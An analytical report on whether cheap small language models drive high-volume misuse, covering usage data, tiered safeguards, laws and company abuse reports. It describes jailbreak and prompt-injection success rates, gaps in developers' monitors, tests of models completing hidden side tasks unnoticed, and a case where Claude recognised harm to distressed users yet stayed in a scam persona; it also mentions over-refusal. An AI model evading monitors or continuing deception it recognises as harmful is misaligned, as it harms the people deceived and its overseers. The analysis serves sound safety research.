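Ramp's data probably deserve more weight than OpenRouter's for ordinary corporate use, because marketplaces were a small part of the industry when figures for both were last available. a16z, the venture capital firm that worked with OpenRouter on the study of 100 trillion tokens, put OpenRouter's traffic in late 2025 at more than 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October 2025. Marketplace data may be the better guide to criminal use, because a spammer cares about price, doesn't need a corporate contract, and can switch models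 by changing a line of code.

### Models on private machines

All these figures leave out models that people run on their own computers. Mozilla.ai made this objection to the OpenRouter study in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. Models under 15 billion parameters are small enough to run well on ordinary graphics cards and even laptops, so their falling share on a paid service may only show that users now run them on their own machines. Mozilla.ai was also promoting a product that tracks such use, but the objection is sound. Aubakirova and colleagues had made it themselves, writing that total use of small models may well have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

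Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen models fit this explanation. They received only 830,000 calls on OpenRouter on August 13, although Qwen models have more than 2 billion downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model files. Llama 3.1 has about 118 million downloads on Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

Downloads are a poor measure of how often models are called, however, because one download can lead to no calls or to a billion. Hugging Face also adds one to its counter every time a program requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year. Among models with a stated size, those under 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads, but many of them can't generate text. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, and it turns text into lists of numbers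 so that a search program can compare passages.

Privately owned graphics cards could carry a lot of traffic that no developer can monitor. As a rough estimate, a card that answers one short call per second answers 86,400 a day, so about 7,400 such cards would match all of OpenRouter's calls on August 13. Gamers and small companies own many millions of suitable cards, and nobody knows how many of them are running language models.

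### Chatbots, routing and search

The largest volumes are probably in consumer products, where the company chooses the model and the user often doesn't know which one answered. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before it answers. Free users who reached a usage limit were moved to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said that month that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. The rest got only fast answers, although a fast model isn't necessarily a small one. OpenAI removed the automatic switch to reasoning for free users that December. It has not published the share of messages that its mini models answer.

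Routing can also add calls to small models without reducing calls to large ones. *Called 10 Million Times a Day* describes an example in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers. A Flash-Lite model first judges how hard each request is, then easy requests go to the larger Flash model and hard ones to Pro, the most capable. A hard request therefore produces one call to a small model and at least one to a large one, so the two tiers can tie in a count of calls even though the small model only sorted the request. Some of the small tier's lead in calls comes from this sorting, which adds almost no risk of its own.

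Google's volume is larger still. In October 2025 the company reported processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products and APIs, or about 43 trillion a day. That is nearly four times what OpenRouter handled on August 13, 2026. Google also reported that customers were using about 7 billion tokens a minute through its API, or about 10 trillion a day. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, about three quarters of Google's tokens came from its own products.

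One of those products is AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which had more than 2 billion monthly users by mid-2025. Google has described the model behind them as a custom version of Gemini but has not given its size. A small model is an obvious choice because the summaries have to appear almost at once and searches are free to users. If Google does use one, small models' lead in calls is probably much larger than any marketplace data suggest, and the accuracy of the summaries would matter more to the volume argument than most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

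## Which safeguards small models have

The volume argument is stronger if developers watch their small models less closely than their large ones. Anthropic did this for help with weapons in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI still do it to some extent for weapons and hacking. Their documents describe few protections against spam and fraud that differ by model tier. The difference is clearest in testing before release, where small models get less attention.

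### Safeguards by ability

Developers assign their strictest safeguards based on what a model can do, not how much they expect it to be used. They test a new model in a few dangerous areas, mainly chemical and biological weapons and hacking, and add protections if its abilities pass a threshold.

Anthropic long did this through AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In October 2025 it released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, although its two previous models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, had come out under the stricter ASL-3. Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, enforces a usage policy and takes ordinary security precautions. ASL-3, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adds classifiers that check conversations as they happen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and can block an answer. It also adds tighter security to make the model's files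 harder to steal. Neither addition is aimed at spam or fraud, so the difference in ASL mattered little to a scammer choosing between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

Because Haiku 4.5 was a smaller class of model, Anthropic used "rule-out" tests, which are meant to show that a model is clearly below the threshold. These automated tests covered biology and the ability to work autonomously, and Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4, another ASL-2 model. The results don't depend on how many people will use the model, which is reasonable for severe harm because a model's ability limits how much damage one user can do. In the harm formula, ability tests help estimate severity but don't account for the number of calls.

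Haiku 4.5 handled ordinary misuse about as safely as the larger models. It responded safely to 99.4% of plainly harmful single requests, compared with 99.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% for Opus 4.1. In conversations of up to fifteen turns, on subjects that included romance scams and violent extremism, it failed no more than 5% of the time in any area, while its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, failed up to 25% of the time in some. Most of Haiku 4.5's failures on single requests involved scientific topics. It occasionally gave general information about biological or radiological weapons, apparently because it assumed that the user was a student or academic. Anthropic judged the information too vague to be dangerous, but an ASL-3 classifier could have blocked such answers when the model itself failed to withhold them.

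### The small models of late 2026

A year later, Anthropic's small model had become too capable for the lighter treatment. Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached a threshold called CB-1, meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Haiku 5.5 therefore has the same protections against such misuse as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, including the kind of automated filters that Haiku 4.5 lacked. More capable models still have stronger safeguards. Opus 5.5 has broader protections, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic put further restrictions on biology and cybersecurity tasks in Fable 5.1, its top general-use model in September.

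Anthropic also tests whether its models refuse harmful tasks when working as agents, before any external filter acts. One test uses 61 coding requests that violate Anthropic's rules, such as requests to write malware. Another gives the model control of a computer and asks it to do 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and "abuse at scale". A third tests the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working.

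| | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |
| Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts | 83.2% | 7.1% | – | 1.0% | – |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On the first two tests, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet and Opus. The gaps are small, given that a single coding request changes the score by 1.6 percentage points. All the models accepted more than a tenth of the harmful tasks, which matters more for a cheap model because an abuser can afford to keep asking.

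Haiku 5.5 is clearly weaker than Opus 5.5 against prompt injection. Most of the remaining weakness appears when the model operates a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 24.4% of the time within 15 attempts. This puts honest users at risk, and Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for browser work.

OpenAI's small models have most of the protections of its larger ones. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for its July models, classes Sol, Terra and Luna all as "High" capability in hacking and in biology and chemistry. A two-stage monitor covers all three. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns one of those areas. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out what kind of help the answer gives and blocks the answer if the risk is too high.

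Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, an extra safeguard that Luna lacks. These classifiers monitor each model's internal numbers as it writes. If the pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until another check decides whether to block it. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model, and says it matches safeguards to each model's abilities. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. OpenAI reports only one pair of figures for the whole family, so the effect of Luna's missing safeguard is unknown.

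GPT-6 Luna, released in September, has the same safeguards as the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also published how often the new models resisted a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. These scores are for the models without the monitors.

| Jailbreaks resisted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
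|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

In the first row, Luna failed about ten times as often as Astra. It still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship from two months earlier, but the comparison favors Luna because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat older models. OpenAI adds that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse too much, including legitimate requests.

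OpenAI also monitors Astra for misconduct as an agent, such as moving private data without permission. It describes this monitor only for Astra and products built on it. A small model may need such a monitor less. In one test, Anthropic measured whether models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor couldn't see the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try.

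The fast models in ChatGPT have changed in the same way as Haiku. GPT‑5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High capability in both areas, according to the *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*. New versions of Sol and Luna replaced it in August 2026, with the same classification and the safeguards described in the July card, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

Google relies more on inference, often using a related model's results for its small models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cites tests of the more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no critical level, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* cites an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* relies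 on results for the model's predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had reached neither a critical level nor a lower "tracked" level.

If the larger model is below a threshold, a weaker one from the same series should be too. Google has still added protections to its cheaper models. The Flash-Lite card mentions recently strengthened mitigations against severe risks. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

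### Less testing for small models

All three companies do less testing on their small models. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's weapons knowledge with automated tests only, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models. OpenAI skipped its tests for "Critical" biological ability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test of the lower threshold. It also did not test whether Luna can control its written reasoning, which a model might do to hide something from a monitor.

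This is a sensible way to use a limited testing budget for severe misuse, but a different omission matters more for aggregate harm. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and counted how many of these replies broke OpenAI's rules. The simulation predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. When OpenAI simulated an older model whose real rates it knew, the estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.2, though by more for rare behaviors.

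That is close to a direct measurement of p in the harm formula, though a policy violation might not hurt anyone and safeguards may stop some of the replies. With a billion replies a day, the harassment rate alone would mean 86,000 violations a day. But OpenAI ran the simulation only for Sol, and a small error in p would matter most for Luna because it is built for high volume.

### Spam, fraud and child abuse material

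Most of the safeguards that differ by tier concern weapons and hacking. The first stage of OpenAI's two-stage monitor checks for those subjects and passes everything else, so a fake delivery notice or a batch of invented product reviews would not normally reach the second stage on any model. Signs of biological, chemical or hacking risk also trigger the account reviews described in the same document. OpenAI has other enforcement against fraud, but the monitoring described in its system cards isn't evidence that it monitors for spam.

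The main defense against spam in an individual call is therefore the model's own refusal. That helps when a request is openly criminal, but a request for a friendly sales email looks the same whether or not the product exists. Spotting the campaign usually requires comparing calls or accounts. Anthropic detects some abuse on its cheapest models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of abuse, including scams and fraud, and describes operations that used Haiku. It doesn't show whether Anthropic catches as large a share of the abuse on Haiku as on Opus, and no developer publishes the share it misses on each tier.

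Protections against child abuse material are the best documented of those that cover every model tier. Anthropic ran the same child-safety tests on Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, with similar results, and Google's Flash and Flash-Lite models must meet set child-safety thresholds before launch. GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's test category for sexual content involving minors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some defenses don't involve the language model. Anthropic and OpenAI compare uploaded images with databases of known abuse images, and US law requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material once they know of it, whichever model the user chose.

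### Calls the developer can hardly see

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their requests and answers after a call is finished. Law firms and hospitals have reason to want this because they handle confidential information. A classifier can still check each call as it passes through. But these contracts weaken account-level detection, which is needed to monitor for high-volume abuse, because investigators can't compare an account's messages from one day to the next. The developer may still have call counts, payment details and classifier scores, and can still see a sudden jump in volume.

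OpenAI's monitor for Astra's misconduct has several gaps. Because of zero-data-retention commitments, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why the monitor stopped a conversation. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to one another, so the monitor checks each one but can't connect them into a complete task or automatically pause the conversation. The monitor doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces. Astra is the company's most closely watched model, so monitoring of Luna probably has similar gaps wherever detection depends on linking calls.

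When people use a model through a reseller or another company's app, the model's developer may see a single customer account for thousands of users. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against one abuser without cutting off everyone else, but this depends on the company supplying the identifiers. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter also group many users under one account. When a cloud company hosts a model for its own customers, it may hold the records instead of the developer.

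Criminals can also hide their identity by using a real customer's account. In one case in Anthropic's misuse report, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to target additional organizations.

Open-weight models have no such records unless the person running them keeps some. Developers train many of these models to refuse harmful requests, but a user with modest skills can remove much of that training. A hosted service that offers open-weight models can keep logs and ban customers, although its rules may be looser than OpenAI's. The claim that small models are monitored less is therefore most accurate for models that people run themselves, which nobody else monitors, and much less accurate for the big developers' own services.

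### Displacement

Misuse can move from a well-guarded model to a less guarded one, which is called displacement. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report fits this pattern. It describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. People used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in these operations, and only one, a case of unauthorized distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits strong safeguards for keeping hackers off its top models, but Fable's price may also have deterred them. The report also presents notable cases, not a representative sample.

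Two of the cases bear more directly on displacement. In one, all of a bird-flu researcher's exchanges were with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had released both under ASL-2, so neither had the real-time weapons classifiers that ASL-3 requires. The other was the distillation case, in which Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, moved from Fable to the older Opus 4.6. Displaced misuse doesn't necessarily move to small models, since Opus 4.6 is not one.

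Anthropic replies that the weaker models added little. This is the reasoning behind ability-based safeguards in general. If a model can't do much to help with a weapon, it matters less that someone reaches it without a filter. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, which let users whose prompts run into Sol's safeguards retry them on a less capable model. The retry option is meant for legitimate users caught by mistake, and it is safe only to the extent that the less capable model can't do the harm.

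The reply is persuasive for weapons, where expertise is scarce, although Anthropic is assessing the consequences of its own release decisions. It becomes less persuasive as small models improve. Haiku went from ASL-2 to CB-1 in twelve months, and older models without the newer filters can stay in service for years. The reply is barely persuasive for spam, because a campaign that needs a million passable emails can switch from Opus to Haiku and save money without losing anything it needs.

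Strict safeguards can fail too. In every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which are techniques that work across many forbidden requests. It often needed only hours, though OpenAI had given it information about the safeguards that real attackers wouldn't have. Some determined users will therefore get past frontier models' safeguards without switching to another model.

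### Which laws respond to heavy use

Company policies assign safeguards according to what a model can do. Laws could instead base their requirements on the number of users, but most of the relevant ones use computing power or revenue.

| Law | Main trigger for the strictest duties | Does heavy use trigger them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | It counts toward designation |
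| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly EU users of an online platform or search engine | Yes, for the service |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations in training, and developer revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | No |

A small model's own training is unlikely to cross the computing thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of the American one. The figure for a newer small model could be much higher, because the European Commission's guidelines also count the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Anthropic says that Haiku 5.5's training data includes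 text generated by other models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the total computing used for its small models.

The EU AI Act places some duties on providers of all general-purpose models, whatever their size, such as publishing a summary of training data, which OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026. Stricter duties, including assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Commission can designate such a model even if it falls below the computing threshold, and its criteria include the numbers of business and individual users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there, which a popular small model could easily exceed. But the Commission has to decide to designate the model, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", so a model that is merely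 popular may not qualify.

The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines based only on how many users they have. Very large ones must assess the risks their services create, reduce them and undergo independent audits. The Commission designated Google Search in 2023, so the Act covers AI Overviews, whatever the size of the model that writes them. The Act doesn't cover models as such. A billion API calls that sort email inside other companies' software would add no users to the count.

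California's law covers a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI if it has trained a large enough model and earns enough, but the law's reporting duties for a new model apply only if that model is above the computing threshold. A developer that made only small models would be exempt even if it had a billion users. The law also targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Ten million separate $500 frauds would cost victims $5 billion without meeting that definition.

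## What AI companies report about abuse

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people who got past their safeguards. These reports are the best public evidence of how criminals use language models, and several of the schemes in them depended on very high volume. But the companies seldom name the model involved, and they don't publish what share of calls on any tier is abusive.

### How the companies find and choose cases

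Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 misuse report for being notable and novel, so they don't reflect everyday misuse. The report includes nine influence operations, six weapons cases and one case under scams and fraud, but these counts don't show how often people use Claude for each.

Companies also can report only the cases they find. Their own detection systems catch many, and tips lead to others. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a Cambodian scam network, and OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a political campaign in Kenya. Careless criminals are presumably the easiest to catch. In one network that OpenAI banned, some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. A spammer who asks only for friendly sales emails leaves much less evidence, so the reports probably miss a lot of high-volume abuse that looks like ordinary use.

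Once a scammer copies text into a messaging app, the AI company usually can't follow it. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation when the operation goes live, and then relies on public sources and data from other companies. For scams, the main evidence of losses is what the scammers typed, and they may have exaggerated to impress their bosses.

Criminals also spread their work over several companies' models, as OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each company sees only part of it. A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) shows how much a single company can miss. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had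 apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open-weight models running locally.

### A network of fake dating apps

The scam that reached the most people in these reports is one that Anthropic calls GTG-15001. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three quarters of the profiles were personas played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, at least 25,000 people who talked with them, and about 2.36 million messages.

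Each message used up part of an allowance, and the apps made money by selling refills, which users bought with in-app coins. The software generated fake likes and visitors, and it tracked which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. The studio also recruited gig workers and mixed their real profiles in with the fake ones. The workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media, which Claude couldn't do, so that suspicious users would see a real face.

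The totals average about 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day. Many people presumably left after a few messages, so those who stayed must have received far more. Writing that many messages by hand, at an assumed 60 an hour, would have taken the studio about 490 people working full time for the two weeks. The claim that cheap text adds nothing to fraud is weakest in cases like this, where the model replaced labor.

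Nobody could have recognized the scam from a single exchange, because the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the conversation showed neither the charges nor the users' false belief. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognized the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway. A classifier that scored each call separately would have passed nearly all 2.36 million messages as harmless. Anthropic says it often catches accounts like these, most of which came through Chinese proxy networks, by looking for signs of account abuse.

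The scam was also a tiny part of overall traffic. It sent about 169,000 messages a day, and OpenRouter alone handled about 3,800 times that many calls on the August day described earlier.

Anthropic doesn't say how much money the users lost. If they spent an average of $20 each, a figure invented for illustration, the loss would be only about 21 cents per message but half a million dollars over two weeks.

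Anthropic also does not say which Claude model played the personas. The only model it describes as small came from another company. For each match, that model offered a gig worker three short replies, and the worker tapped one to send it. Small models wrote almost all of the text if the Claude model was Haiku, but a larger model wrote most of it if the Claude model was Sonnet or Opus.

Cost doesn't settle the question. At Haiku 4.5's list price, 94 calls of the typical size given earlier would have cost about 20 cents per person, and a model ten times as expensive would have cost about $2. The real costs were probably higher, because a chatbot processes the whole conversation again before each reply. Even so, a user who bought a few refills could have covered the cost of either model.

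### OpenAI's scam cases

OpenAI's cases involve far fewer victims, who seem to have lost more money each. In February 2026 OpenAI described a scam it named "Date Bait", which was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". The scammers, very likely based in Cambodia, used paid advertisements for a fake dating agency to reach young men in Indonesia. A chatbot running on an OpenAI model posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men into larger and larger payments.

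The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. These ranges are too wide to give a useful value for severity. The average loss would be about $67 if 900 victims a month paid a total of $2,000 a day, but $1,350 if 200 victims a month paid a total of $9,000 a day. OpenAI also reproduced a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from one victim. OpenAI converted this to $12,000, but the sum is closer to $1,200 at recent exchange rates.

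The same report describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. Individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, again according to what the scammers typed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) covers the network that WhatsApp had flagged. The network, which probably operated in or near Poipet, Cambodia, ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members also impersonated police to collect invented fines. OpenAI estimates that the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. The scammers mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but the total losses are unknown. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed escape attempts, so some of the people running the scams may have been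 victims of forced labor.

OpenAI doesn't say which model was used in any of these cases. Most of the scammers used ChatGPT, which often chooses the model for the user, so they may not have known which one they were using.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that every scam operation the company had banned that year used AI primarily as a "scaling and efficiency tool". Scammers added it to their existing methods, using it for translation, correspondence and social media posts.

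In terms of the harm formula, AI increased the number of attempts more than the damage from each one, as the volume argument predicts. But OpenAI didn't measure how much faster or larger the scams became, so the share of the harm that AI added could be anywhere from slight to most of it. OpenAI also thought targeted advertisements were a key driver of the Indonesian scam, and a scammer has to pay for those no matter how little the text costs.

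The 2025 description may already be out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI still called it unusual for a scam to combine an automated chatbot with people typing prompts by hand. Two months later, the dating-app studio was running automated conversations through thousands of personas. The studio had built its business around AI and probably could not have run the same apps at that size without a language model.

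*Scam operations* also has the closest thing to an abuse rate in any of these reports. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. It estimated that people checked for scams millions of times a month, which implies that scammers used ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI doesn't explain what it counts as one use, or how it estimated the scams it hadn't caught. Three checks also don't necessarily offset one use by a scammer, because a check protects one person who was already suspicious, while a scammer may send the same translated message to hundreds of people.

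### Influence operations that few people noticed

Propaganda campaigns have produced a great deal of AI text for very small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that likely originated in China. In one, the operators posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found received little or no visible engagement.

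OpenAI placed the campaigns in Category One, the lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. This means the content stayed on one platform and didn't spread to a wider audience. OpenAI has a stake in the debate over data centers, and accounts linked to the second campaign also spread false claims about the company. But it had little reason to understate the campaigns' reach.

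Anthropic reported a similar result for a larger operation. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 invented news sites. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. They reached Category Two, meaning they spread across the operation's own sites and accounts but no further.

Campaigns did better when they already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare material that a local radio station broadcast daily. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. In another case, a Russia-linked user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. The most viewed was seen more than 150,000 times on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed was seen 57 times on an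 account with 827. The tweets weren't identical and the accounts differed in other ways, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI text.

Multiplying the number of AI-written articles by a typical harm per article would therefore overestimate the damage. But the companies often catch these operations before they can build an audience, as Anthropic says it did with the French agency. An operation that found a large audience without being caught wouldn't appear in the reports. Visible engagement can also miss some harm. For example, the agency designed its articles to raise its sites' search rankings, and people can find a false article through a search without liking or sharing it.

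### A spam program that used GPT-4o mini

An outside security company, SentinelOne, reported the clearest case of high-volume abuse of a small model. Its *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025, described a program that wrote spam with GPT-4o mini and posted it through contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites. The program's files listed more than 420,000 websites as targets, and by January 2025 it had delivered messages to more than 80,000 of them.

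Each message briefly described the recipient's business, so no two were the same and filters had trouble recognizing them. The messages advertised a service that promised to raise a site's Google ranking. It cost about $30 a month and was a scam, according to 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam*.

At current prices, 420,000 calls of the typical size would cost about $91 on the small tier, or roughly three customers' first monthly payments, and about $7,300 on the frontier tier, or more than 240 such payments. The spammer had other expenses, including services for getting past websites' defenses, but the difference in model cost could determine whether such a cheap offer is worth advertising. The choice of model probably mattered much less for the dating apps, because each person might buy several refills.

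Each message probably did very little harm. If 80,000 shop owners each spent ten seconds deleting one, they would have lost about 220 hours in total. SentinelOne doesn't say how many bought the service. It also found a similar spam message from 2023 that matched a fixed template in the program's files, so the business had been sending spam before it used GPT-4o mini. The model's contribution was the extra messages that got through because each one was different, and nobody has measured how many there were.

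OpenAI disabled the program's API key and thanked SentinelOne for sharing its research. The program's files dated back to September 2024, so OpenAI's monitoring had either missed it or failed to stop it for months. That monitoring may have improved since then, but the case suggests that a spammer can make hundreds of thousands of calls to a small model without being stopped. The case became known only because outsiders obtained the program's files.

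### Alibaba's copying of Claude

The largest campaign by volume targeted a more expensive model. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. That is 64 times the number of messages in the dating case, although over a longer period. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

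This was unauthorized distillation, like the campaigns described earlier, and it targeted Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, a fixed prompt made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models.

Anthropic's count grew quickly. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a June letter, Anthropic told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. July alone can't account for the increase, because even 3 million exchanges a day would have added only 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, twice the number in the letter. The additional exchanges must have taken place late in June or been attributed to Alibaba only later. The reported size of a known campaign can therefore depend heavily on when the company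 counts.

The accusation is disputed in China. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety" and said that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic has since accused of training on purchased Claude conversations. Alibaba hadn't answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article came out.

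Even if Anthropic's count is right, an exchange in this campaign isn't comparable to a message that deceives someone. The direct harm was to Anthropic's business. Anthropic argues that copying also puts the public at risk, because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. That harm would occur later, when someone misused the copy, and it would depend on what the copying added to a model Alibaba could already build.

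### Why the cases don't give an abuse rate

The companies describe the size of each case differently, and only two of these cases can be assigned to a tier with confidence.

| Case | Size | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AkiraBot | 420,000 websites targeted | GPT-4o mini |
| Dating apps | 2.36 million messages | Unnamed Claude model, plus another company's small model |
| Indonesian dating scam | Hundreds of victims a month | Unnamed OpenAI model |
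| Poipet network | Hundreds of targets | Unnamed OpenAI model |
| French agency's news sites | 8,913 articles | Unnamed Claude model |
| Alibaba's distillation | 151 million exchanges | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

Anthropic names a small Claude model, Haiku 4.5, in only one of the 2026 cases, that of the bird-flu researcher described earlier. It doesn't report how many cases involved each model, so either Opus or Haiku could account for all but a few of them.

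The near-absence of Fable and Mythos from Anthropic's cases may not mean that abuse happens mostly on models lower in the range. Besides the safeguards and price mentioned earlier, limited availability could explain it. Mythos wasn't open to the general public, and Fable came out partway through the period, so criminals had less opportunity to use either. Fable may also have handled few calls. If it handled 1% of Claude's traffic and people abused it as often per call as the other models, a random set of 40 cases would still include no Fable case about two times out of three.

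Comparing abuse rates between tiers requires the number of abusive calls and the total number of calls on each. Companies do not publish the totals, and they know only about the abuse they caught. For example, suppose a developer finds ten criminal operations on its small model and twenty equally large ones on its frontier model, and the small model has ten times the traffic. The rate of known abuse per call is then twenty times higher on the frontier model. But if the developer catches half of the operations on the frontier model and only one in forty on the small one, there are actually 40 operations on the frontier model and 400 on the small one, and the two rates are equal. Nobody outside the companies knows the detection rates, and the companies may not know them either.

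The Alibaba figure has the same problem. The campaign was about 1.6% of Opus's traffic over the three months if Opus handled 100 million calls a day, and 0.16% if it handled a billion. Either way, one company's effort to copy Claude would account for most of the measured abuse, and a developer could learn almost nothing from the rate about how often Opus helps cheat or injure someone.

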